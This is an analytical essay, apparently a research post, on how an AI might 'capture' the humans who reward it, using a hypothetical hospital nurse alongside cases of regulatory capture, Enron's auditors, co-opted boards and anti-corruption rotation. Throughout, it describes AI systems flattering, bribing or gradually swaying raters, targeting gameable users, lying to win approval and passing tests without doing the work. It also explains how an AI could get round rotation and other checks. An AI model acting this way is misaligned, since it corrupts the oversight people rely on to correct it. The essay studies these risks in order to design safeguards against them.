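The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX is not clear evidence of capture. Boeing gave the agency an incomplete picture of MCAS, and officials might well have objected if they had known more, so they resemble the mistaken nurse more than the captured one. Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes, because the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. But an agency that can't examine a system itself is unlikely to discover its mistakes, and it has a strong reason not to look for problems it lacks the staff to resolve.

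The Boeing employees had professional duties and could take a concern to the FAA, whereas an AI that summarises its own work for a nurse has no such duties. A second AI could check the first, but if the nurse can't assess the second one either, she just depends on that one instead, and many other issuers may rely on it too.

### Losing the ability to check

The FAA could in principle have hired more engineers, but an issuer who works with an AI every day may lose an ability she once had. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, wears down the skills that overseeing them requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators get less practice as machines do more by themselves, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they must take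 over.

Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that an agent will do what its plan says. Poor oversight can also make the AI worse through training. If a nurse approves more mistakes as her skills fade, and the developer trains the AI on her approvals, the AI learns to make more of the kinds of mistakes she misses.

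Sharma and colleagues wrote a position paper, which gathers evidence for a view but doesn't test it. Not every lost skill matters. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and is just as able to act on their own values. A nurse who forgets how to lay out a rota is in much the same position. But if she forgets how to trace a patient who has gone missing from the waiting list, she can no longer judge the AI's work.

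Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations train overseers to recognise fatigue and give them work that preserves their skills. The hospital could have the nurse trace 40 randomly chosen patients by hand each month before she reads the AI's summary. She would have to draw them from the original referrals, because patients the AI has dropped won't appear on its list, and the AI must not be able to edit those referrals. If the AI has dropped 5% of patients, a sample of 40 has about an 87% chance of including at least one. If it has dropped 1%, the chance is only about 33%, rising to about 70% over three months of fresh samples.

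The nurse also needs to know that the hospital could cope if she withheld the score. To test this, the hospital could run the waiting list without the AI for one week each year. If the staff couldn't manage, the hospital could train or hire people before a nurse had to decide whether to withhold a score.

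## Telling a captured issuer from one who has changed their mind

In January the hospital's nurse gives the AI its score when the average wait is short. By June she also gives it in months when the average wait has risen. She may have met patients in severe pain and decided that urgent cases should go first, even if everybody else waits longer. If so, the scheme is working, because a reward that only people can grant is meant to make the AI follow their goals as those goals change. Or she may have come to care about the AI's score instead of the waits, and her scores could be the same in either case.

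The hospital could avoid the question by making her apply January's standards permanently. The AI would then gain nothing by changing her standards, but it would also keep pursuing short average waits after she had found a good reason to want something else.

### Whose preferences should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences an AI should satisfy when people's preferences change, partly because of the AI. Their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, tracks the state of the world and the person's cognitive state, both of which the AI's actions can change. The cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person judges the AI, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which scores every action, and the same action can score differently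 in two cognitive states.

In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates each step at 10 if the AI leaves him alone and at −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. Seeing one converts him, and he then rates each further one at 100. Suppose the AI tries to satisfy whatever Bob wants at the time. Over two steps, it should leave him alone, since that totals 20 and converting him totals −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, it should convert him, since that totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone totals 30.

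Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find a serious problem with each:

| Rule | What the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Over a long enough period, it can pay to change them |
| Final reward | The preferences the person ends up with | It permits any influence that the person comes to approve of |
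| Initial reward | The preferences the person started with | It locks them in, and the AI may still change the person in order to satisfy them |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on those, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, without altering how they develop | It may leave the AI almost nothing to do |
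| Myopic reward | Current preferences, ignoring all later effects | Some influence works at once, as clickbait does, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's behaviour at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only behaviour that qualifies |

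The initial-reward rule holds the nurse to her standards from January. If the AI had already captured her by then, the rule would preserve the capture. Asking her about her standards again each year might not help, because a captured nurse could confirm the ones she has.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it has, she is glad and wants it to do so again. The numbers in her case are the same as in Bob's. Yet many people would favor Diana's preferences after the nudge and Bob's preferences before his conversion, and no rule based only on the numbers can match both judgments.

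Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Because AIs can't avoid influencing people, Kanwal and Tran would rather limit the influence than forbid it. Their proposed AI pursues its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within several limits. One of these, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person may be with what happened, judged by the preferences they end up with. A thoroughly captured nurse would be perfectly satisfied, so this limit alone can't detect capture. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and have not tested it.

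The hospital has one advantage over Bob's AI because the nurse acts for somebody else. The hospital needs to find out whether the January nurse or the June nurse is serving the patients, and it doesn't have to decide which one is the real nurse.

### Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof

Students of regulation face a similar problem, since an official may adopt an industry's view because it is right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to take the railways' view increasingly as it aged. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only that one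 interested observer predicted they would.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

- **The public interest:** an account of it that is specific enough for others to prove wrong.
- **A shift:** evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
- **Action and intent:** evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

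Neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry is enough to prove capture. The industry could also benefit from a mistake, a coincidence or a good policy. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases. They think the American case that comes closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished airline regulator, but even there the evidence of what the airlines did and intended is insufficient.

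In the AI's case, the hospital can supply the first item by asking patients' representatives to write down what they want from the waiting list. This resembles Carpenter's suggestion in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is to look at the laws Congress has passed. The representatives can revise the document when they change their minds, but neither the nurse nor the AI can. A shift is also easier to show in a nurse than in a regulator, because the hospital can give the same piece of work to several nurses.

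Developers can see what the AI did from its logs, but its intent is harder to establish. Training on approval can teach an AI to win issuers over without planning to, and its written reasoning is a poor guide to its motives. Developers could instead run copies of the AI in identical situations, telling some that the nurse controls the score and others that a stranger does. If the copies do the nurse favours mainly when told she controls the score, the favours depend on the reward. Treating her the same either way proves little, because the AI may have learned to please everybody or recognised the test.

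The hospital needs evidence of intent to accuse the AI of capturing the nurse on purpose. To decide whether to keep relying on her scores, it only needs to know whether they still serve the patients and, if not, whether contact with the AI is the cause.

### Issuers who had no contact with the AI

Suppose a group of hospitals employs 200 nurses to decide on an AI's requests to postpone operations. The hospitals pick 100 nurses at random to work with the AI every day for six months, while the other 100 have no contact with it. They then give each of 100 new requests to one nurse from each group. The nurses who worked with the AI grant 70, and the others grant 50.

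The hospitals chose the nurses at random, so the gap can't come from nurses who already liked the AI choosing to work with it. Both groups judged the same requests, so the AI didn't save its best ones for nurses it knew. If contact made no difference, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time, though with only 20 nurses in each group it could easily be luck.

Something about the arrangement therefore probably changed the nurses' decisions, but it may not have been the AI. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how developers can influence how people express preferences, so that their answers fit the assumptions of the training method. If the hospitals gave an extra training course to the nurses who worked with the AI, the course could explain the gap.

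If both groups had the same training, the AI influenced the nurses in Carroll and colleagues' sense, since the nurses' judgements differ from what they would have been without it. They may have learned when it is safe to postpone an operation, or come to care about different things for good reasons, or the AI may have misled or captured them. The 50% figure could also be wrong even though the AI had no part in it, since nurses who don't know the system may refuse too much.

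A comparison group can also be hard to maintain. If the two groups talk at lunch, the nurses who work with the AI may influence the others and shrink the difference between the groups. If every nurse already uses the same AI at home, the hospitals have nobody to compare them with.

### Blind second judgements

The hospitals next ask a panel of experienced nurses, who have never dealt with the AI, to judge the same 100 requests. The panel sees the patients' full records but doesn't know who made each request or what the first two nurses decided. It concludes that the nurses should have granted 60.

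| Group | Good requests granted (of 60) | Bad requests granted (of 40) | Total granted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with the AI | 48 | 2 | 50 | 14 |
| Six months with the AI | 58 | 12 | 70 | 14 |

Ten of the 20 extra approvals were improvements, because the nurses who knew the AI recognised good requests that the others had missed, and the other ten were mistakes. Both groups made 14 errors, so hospitals that compared only the totals would see no difference, but 12 of the errors made by nurses who knew the AI were in its favour, compared with two in the other group. The nurses who knew the AI still refused 28 bad requests that would have gone through if nobody had checked. If this is capture, it is what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which the public loses something but is still better off than with no regulation.

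The panel's judgement will also vary. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over three to five sessions. The 404 people they analysed changed their answers about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. These were members of the public, so trained nurses may be more consistent. If each panel member independently errs on 10% of requests, a majority vote of three members will be wrong on about 3%.

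A blind panel can also be fooled. The paid evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written each answer, yet they accepted more wrong answers after its training. The panel therefore has to check the patients' records instead of relying on the AI's account, much as follow-up checks tested auditors' reports in an experiment in Gujarat, India.

The hospitals can use the same method on the nurses by removing the AI's name from some requests and mixing these with requests from doctors. If a nurse grants a bad request when she knows the AI made it but refuses a similar one without the name, her opinion of the AI is influencing her decision. That could be loyalty or too much trust in an AI that is usually right.

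Even then, the hospitals may not know what a nurse wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. Similarly, a nurse who approves a delay may think delays don't matter, or may believe this one frees a surgeon for an urgent case. If her belief about the surgeon is false, evidence can correct it.

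Confusing the two can have serious consequences if the AI learns its goals from her approvals. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in a simple example, an AI that gives even slightly too much weight to a step towards a goal can stay at that step forever. The hospital's AI might keep postponing operations even when there were no urgent cases to make room for.

### Planted cases

The mere possibility of capture makes approvals less informative. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, shows this for an extreme case in which a manipulator can make people do anything and treats them all alike regardless of their preferences. An observer who knows only that this manipulation may have happened can learn nothing about people's preferences from their behaviour, even if nobody has manipulated them.

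In practice the loss is smaller. Suppose half of all requests are good, and an honest nurse grants 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A request she grants has an 80% chance of being good. If there is also a 50% chance that she is captured and grants everything, that chance falls to 60%.

The hospitals can recover some of that information by planting requests that a nurse should clearly refuse, such as one to postpone an operation when the patient's record shows delay would be dangerous. Suppose an honest nurse mistakenly grants 10% of these, and a captured nurse grants half. If each nurse gets ten planted requests, and the hospitals investigate anyone who grants four or more, they will investigate about 1% of honest nurses and 83% of captured ones.

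If the nurse missed the warning in the record, showing it to her will probably correct her. But a captured nurse may also reverse her decision because somebody is watching, and then go on as before.

Planted cases only work where almost everyone agrees on the answer. They can identify a nurse who has stopped protecting patients from obvious harm, but not one who now thinks urgency matters more than the average wait. The hospitals must also write the cases without the AI's help and keep it from finding out which ones are planted, or it could warn the nurse.

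### The issuer's verdict after a period away

For questions without an agreed answer, the hospitals could ask the nurses to judge the same requests again after three months without the AI. If the nurses go back to refusing requests they granted while in regular contact with the AI, that contact may have been sustaining their earlier view.

Some nurses would change their answers anyway, so the nurses who never worked with the AI should judge the requests again too. Ordinary inconsistency should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. If a nurse judges 100 requests twice and changes 20 verdicts, inconsistency alone would produce 16 or more changes against the AI about 0.6% of the time. But a nurse with that result may have forgotten something true that the AI taught her, so the hospitals should ask why she changed her mind.

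They learn less if she stands by her decisions, since the AI's influence may take longer than three months to fade. Relying on her later verdict has the same weakness as the final-reward rule, because lasting capture would leave her satisfied with what she did. A nurse who took a bribe also has a reason to defend the approvals she sold, and one who misses the AI may feel more loyal to it than before.

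### Asking the people the issuer serves

Suppose nurses who knew the AI granted 12 bad requests. They withdraw five approvals when they see the full records, and another four after three months away from the AI. Misunderstanding probably explains the first five, and continued contact with the AI may explain the next four. The nurses stand by the other three. They may have honestly changed their minds, or the AI may have captured them in a way that lasted.

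An issuer's decisions alone may never show whether they have been captured or have changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They could have been getting tired or working out what they really thought, and the record of their choices couldn't show which. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

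Reasons help because the hospitals can test them. If a nurse says that urgent cases should come first, the hospitals can give her requests where following that principle would lower the AI's score. She probably means it if she still follows it, but if she drops it whenever it would hurt the AI, she is probably protecting the AI. The AI may, however, have persuaded her of a principle that nearly always favors it, and then the hospitals will find few such requests to give her.

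The hospitals can then ask the patients' representatives whether to adopt the principle, with someone other than the AI explaining the arguments on both sides. If the representatives adopt it, the hospitals should reward the AI for following it, even if the AI suggested it first. If they reject it, the nurse has to apply their standards, even if she is sincere. The hospitals can make this decision without knowing whether she was captured, as long as the AI hasn't also won over the representatives. A chatbot user who rates her own conversations acts for nobody else, so there is no one to consult, and this doesn't settle which of the eight rules to use.

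## Independence requirements for issuers

To find out whether an AI has captured a nurse who grants its rewards, a hospital needs comparison groups, planted cases and months of waiting, and it may still not be sure. It would do better to choose issuers whom the AI has few ways to influence. Independence rules try to limit that influence by removing ties through which the AI, or anyone who gains from its rewards, can affect an issuer's selection, income, information or future.

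People often treat independence as something an auditor or director either has or lacks. It is easier to check if we break it into six questions:

- **Selection:** who chooses the issuer?
- **Pay:** who pays her?
- **Dismissal:** who can remove her?
- **Later work:** who may hire her afterwards?
- **Information:** who supplies the facts she judges by?
- **Identity:** does the AI know who she is?

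An issuer can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, if the hospital appoints and pays the nurses who score the AI, but the AI draws up the staff rota, the AI can choose which nurses are on duty when the score is due.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

American law requires publicly traded companies to have outside auditors check their financial reports. The auditor is the issuer, and the investors and lenders who rely on the reports are the principal. But *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that the companies hire, pay and fire the auditors.

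In 2001 the energy company Enron cut its past reported profits by $650 million and soon collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen also audited Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and WorldCom, which later cut its reported profits by $9 billion. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes the ties between auditors and their clients at the time, which cover the first four questions.

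Managers could choose and replace their company's auditor. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so an auditor who writes one risks losing the client. A firm as large as Andersen could survive the loss, but the career of the partner in charge of the account might suffer.

The client also paid the auditor, both for the audit and for other services. By 1999, services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits. In June 2000 the US securities regulator proposed banning auditors from selling many of these services to the companies they audited. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the regulator a letter arguing that Andersen's double role was valuable to investors. David Duncan, the Andersen partner who led the Enron audit, had written it. Forty-six members of Congress also questioned the reforms, and the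 regulator settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors.

Staff moved between Enron and its auditor, Andersen, so an Andersen employee might be auditing former colleagues or a future employer. Patent examiners similarly deal with law firms that may later hire them.

Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards. The group made recommendations about the Enron account, but Andersen's leaders overruled them. Although the group's members did not answer to Enron, they answered to a firm that earned fees from it.

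The Enron case can't show which of these ties harmed the audit. Other large accounting firms had similar ties, so the ties alone don't explain why the audit failed so badly. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse, and that researchers disagree about whether consulting fees bias auditors.

### How auditors drift towards a client's view

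Moore and colleagues think that few auditors decide to cheat. They suggest that Andersen's auditors may have come to approve Enron's accounts one step at a time. In their hypothetical sequence, the auditor lets through a practice in the first year that the rules barely allow. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor lets that through too, partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting the first two mistakes, hoping that the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up the violation together.

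The same thing could happen to the nurse. In March, the AI leaves a patient out of the average wait, which seems reasonable because he asked to postpone his operation until after a holiday. In April, it leaves out patients who missed a phone call, and in May, patients nobody has called. If the nurse objects in May, she has to explain why she approved the figures in April.

This is easier because people notice evidence for the conclusion that suits them and look harder for flaws in other evidence. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve or reject accounts that the client has written. Objecting immediately and certainly harms the objector, while someone who lets the matter pass may never be found out.

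Experiments support part of this account. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that affiliation with someone who had a stake in the outcome swayed people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

Penalties are a poor remedy if issuers don't realize they are biased. The threat of losing 40,000 may stop a nurse from taking a bribe, but it won't deter one who sincerely thinks the AI's figures are fair. Disclosure may not help either. Moore and colleagues cite research in which people were still swayed by advice they knew was meant to manipulate them, and warn that advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest.

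Moore and colleagues propose removing the ties between auditors and clients instead. Auditors would sell only audits. Each firm would serve a fixed term, during which the client could not fire it, and then a different firm would take over. Nobody who worked on an audit could take a job with the client. The board's audit committee would choose the auditor, and the auditor would make its own assessments instead of approving the client's.

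They also describe a proposal by Joshua Ronen under which companies would buy insurance against lawsuits over false accounts, and the insurer would hire the auditor. Since it would pay the claims, the insurer would have good reason to want a strict auditor. A hospital could similarly let whoever compensates harmed patients appoint the nurse. That body might make her too strict, though, since it would pay for the AI's mistakes but gain nothing from shorter waits.

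### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested several such changes together. Since 1996, the state had required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an annual environmental audit. Auditors needed regular recertification, couldn't audit the same plant indefinitely, and could lose their licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. That was less than the cost of taking the readings, which some auditors had apparently skipped.

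In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and leave it unchanged for the rest.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
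| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Staff from engineering colleges, who repeated 20% of them unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

To check the auditors' reports under the old system, the researchers sent the same colleges to some of its plants near the end of the second year. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, whereas the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

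The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't have come entirely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new system still put 39% of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

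About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner water. Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

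Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where they found pollution less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed what plants did mainly where the reports had serious consequences. Likewise, an honest nurse may have little effect on the hospital's AI if a withheld score has almost no consequences for the AI.

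### Why the parts may need each other

Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also argue that some of the changes would have done little alone. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money without taking any readings. Checks have less effect if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment won't help if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit.

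Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, after falling during the first. But every plant in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump.

The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. The experiment also provides more evidence about deliberate cheating, such as inventing a reading, than about gradual drift, in which an auditor may absorb a client's view without realizing it. Random assignment could help with both problems.

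A hospital could copy most of the Gujarat package. A regional body would pay the nurses and assign them to AIs at random, and other staff would repeat a fifth of the nurses' checks against patients' records. If a nurse granted ten bad requests, the checkers would have about an 89% chance of reviewing at least one. The hospital's checkers could find out whether a patient was missing from the list, but they couldn't measure whether a delay was fair the way the checkers in Gujarat could measure what came out of a pipe.

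### Directors who judge the person who chose them

A company's board of directors hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them, all on behalf of the shareholders. Boards usually count a director as independent if they have no job or important business with the company, regardless of how they got onto the board. Shareholders vote on directors, but they almost always accept a list that the chief executive has at least approved.

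In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) call directors co-opted if they joined after the chief executive took office. In a sample of large, medium and small American companies from 1996 to 2010, co-opted directors made up 47% of the average board. Ordinary turnover can bring a board to that level, even if no one tries to fill it with friends. If the longest-serving of ten directors is replaced each year, half the board will be co-opted five years after the chief executive takes office.

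Chief executives earned more, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment, when more of the directors had joined under them ("co-opted" directors). When the co-opted share rose by one standard deviation, the link between poor company performance and the chief executive losing the job weakened by about two-thirds. The usual measure of independence explained little of this. Co-opted directors who were independent on paper behaved much like other co-opted directors. Independent directors who were on the board before the chief executive took over were associated with stricter supervision, but they made up only about 35% of the average board.

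Companies often describe a dismissal as a voluntary departure, so Coles and colleagues had to guess who had been forced out, and they counted anyone who left before 60. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a successful chief executive may stay long enough to see most of the board replaced. Their results held when they controlled for time in office.

They also used a rule change that followed the scandals of 2001 and 2002, when American stock exchanges required listed companies to have mostly independent directors. Companies that fell short appointed new directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the current chief executive. The rule therefore raised the proportions of both independent and co-opted directors, and the results after this change were broadly similar.

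Researchers disagree about whether the new rules restrained pay. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2009), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure*, estimated that chief executives' pay fell by about 17% at the companies that the rules affected most, relative to the others. Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2012), in *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited*, traced 74% of that difference to two unusual companies out of 865, which leaves a fall of about 4%. They also found that pay rose when companies had to make their pay committees fully independent, particularly where shareholders were watching closely.

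That last result counts against the view that independent directors hold pay down. But high pay isn't always a sign of capture, since a board may pay more to attract a better chief executive or to compensate for a riskier job.

Later research on co-opted boards is mixed. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that these boards were less likely to adopt rules for taking back executives' pay, especially at companies more likely to have to use them. The review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes another view, that sympathetic directors protect managers from pressure for quick results and let them plan further ahead.

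An AI could end up with co-opted issuers without asking for them or ever speaking to them. Suppose a developer regularly drops the human raters who disagree most with its current model's verdicts, on the assumption that they are careless. Some will be, but after several rounds the remaining raters will tend to judge things as the AI does.

### Issuers who work for the developer

An AI's developer often chooses, pays and can dismiss the people who rate it. Whether this is a problem depends on whom the raters act for. If they are telling the company which of two answers is clearer, they act for the company, which loses out when they are wrong. But if they are deciding on the public's behalf whether a model is safe to release, the company gains from their approval whether or not the model is safe.

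Employees who make that second kind of decision are in a similar position to Andersen's internal standards group. They may see a problem clearly and still lose the argument to colleagues who want the product released. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts. The company may simply have misjudged the evidence, but testers who work for the developer can't do much when that happens.

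Developers could pay into a common pool, from which an outside body would hire evaluators and assign them at random. This would weaken the evaluators' ties to any one company, but not necessarily to the AI. An outside evaluator who uses the AI she evaluates to draft her reports and organise her week depends on it as much as an employee would. Few people may have the skills to evaluate an advanced AI, and many of them may hope to work for a developer later.

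### Issuers who see only the AI's account

An issuer whose appointment and pay depend on no one may still know only what the AI tells her. Replacing the users in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues would not have exposed the chatbot's lies about tickets, because new users couldn't have seen the error message either.

The Gujarat auditors could take their own readings, but the plants knew when they were coming, so a plant could run its filters that day and switch them off afterwards. The colleges' unannounced visits made this harder. Likewise, if the hospital's AI can predict that the nurse will inspect records on the last Friday of the month, it can restore the missing patients on Thursday. The nurse should choose the records and the day herself, and read them in a system that the AI can't edit.

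The issuer should also estimate the average wait from the records before she sees the AI's figure. If her estimate is 14 weeks and the AI reports nine, the AI has to explain the difference. If she sees the AI's figure first, she may look only for reasons to accept it.

### Hiding the issuer from the AI

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained used cues about its users to identify the 2% whose feedback it could game. An AI with no information about the person rating it can't adapt its behaviour to them.

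Suppose 10% of issuers are gameable. An honest report wins approval from 60% of issuers of either kind, while a flattering one wins approval from 95% of the gameable issuers but only 20% of the rest. If the AI can tell them apart, it does best by flattering the gameable issuers and being honest with the rest, which earns approval 63.5% of the time. If it can't, it does better to be honest with everyone, which earns approval 60% of the time, than to flatter everyone, which earns it only 27.5% of the time.

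Hiding the issuers' identities therefore protects the few who are easiest to manipulate, but it doesn't protect against a weakness that most issuers share. With these numbers, flattering every issuer benefits the AI once more than about 53% of them are gameable. For example, Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass simple tests without knowing anything about the individual students who would check its work.

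Hiding issuers' identities from the AI also makes bribery harder. If an AI doesn't know which nurse will score it, it can't target her with a favour such as tutoring her son. It could do favours for every nurse, but that would take more work. A nurse who wants a favour could still tell the AI who she is. Elections deal with a similar problem through the secret ballot, which stops voters from proving to a buyer how they voted. A hospital could show the AI only a total that combines several nurses' scores over three months, so that no nurse could prove what she had granted. But the AI would then learn less about which of its work was good.

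The hospital must still know which nurse granted each score so that it can check her work. It has to keep those records, the rota and the payroll away from the AI. It should also clear anything the AI has stored about individual nurses, since a chatbot that keeps information about its users can recognise them later.

The AI may still be able to guess who scored it. If four nurses are equally likely to have done so, each starts with a 25% chance. Suppose the score arrives with a comment whose phrasing is three times as likely to come from one nurse as from any of the others. The chance that she wrote it rises to 50%, and a second clue of the same strength raises it to 75%. The hospital could reduce such clues by replacing comments with a fixed form and sending out all scores at the same hour.

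It could also draw issuers from a much larger group. If any of 400 nurses across a region might be scoring the AI, the same comment would raise the chance that a particular nurse is the scorer from 0.25% to only about 0.75%. But most of those nurses would never have worked with this AI or this hospital's patients, and they might refuse requests that a local nurse would have recognised as good.

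## Rotating issuers

Independence rules mostly cover the ties an issuer has when she starts, but she can still form ties to the AI on the job. Rotation is meant to prevent this by replacing issuers, on a schedule or by lot, before they can form a lasting relationship with the AI.

Many of the ways an AI could capture an issuer take time, and rotation limits that time. If someone else takes over the scoring, a nurse can't return the AI's favours with good scores later, and she has had less time to come to trust it or depend on it. Rotation does much less to protect against a single large bribe, or an argument that persuades her in one conversation.

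### Bribery between strangers

In 1998 the German government issued a directive to regularly rotate officials in posts at risk of corruption. Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn, described the experiment in *Staff Rotation* (1999), and published it in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

Participants, most of them students, played 30 rounds in pairs. One played a firm and the other an official, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round the firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, for a fee of two. If she accepted, Abbink tripled the amount she received. She then chose between an honest option, which gave each player 36 talers, and a harmful one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three from each of the 16 other people in the session. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players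 would lose everything they had earned.

A bribe of six talers followed by the harmful choice leaves each player with 48 talers, 12 more than they would get by being honest. But the official ends up with 54 if she takes the bribe and then chooses the honest option. If she will never knowingly deal with that firm again, only a sense of obligation stops her from doing this. If she deals with the same firm every time, she gains six talers by cheating it but risks losing 12 in every later round.

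Abbink gave 54 people a new partner each round and compared them with 18 pairs from an earlier study who had stayed together:

| | Same partner throughout | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds in which the official chose the harmful option | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| How much more firms offered after a harmful choice than after an honest one, in talers | 3.43 | 1.20 |

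Rotation cut bribes by 44% and harmful choices by 67%. Firms offered less, and officials did less in return for what they received. The second effect is less certain, because when Abbink compared offers of similar size, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. Some officials still returned a stranger's favour, just as the Munich students favoured producers who had given them gifts.

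Later experiments found broadly similar results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that when officials dealt with strangers, those in both countries were less likely to grant the favor a bribe was meant to buy. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

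An AI could get round rotation in ways that these firms could not. Abbink's players could not recognise one another, so no firm could build a reputation for generosity or reward an official after the round had ended. The hospital's AI stays in place as the nurses rotate. If nurses tell each other that it looks after those who score it well, a newcomer may expect the same treatment even though she has never dealt with it. The AI might also help her next year, when she has moved to another ward and no longer scores it.

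### How short a term must be

The experiments don't say how often to rotate people who are becoming dependent on an AI. Oberman's model of reliance gives one way to work it out. In that model, a message that builds reliance costs the AI c in approval now and adds h of reliance, which earns it ah in every later round. If the relationship ends after N rounds, the first message has N − 1 rounds in which to repay its cost. With a discount factor of g, and no fading of reliance within the term, it benefits the AI only if:

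ah(g + g² + … + g^(N−1)) > c

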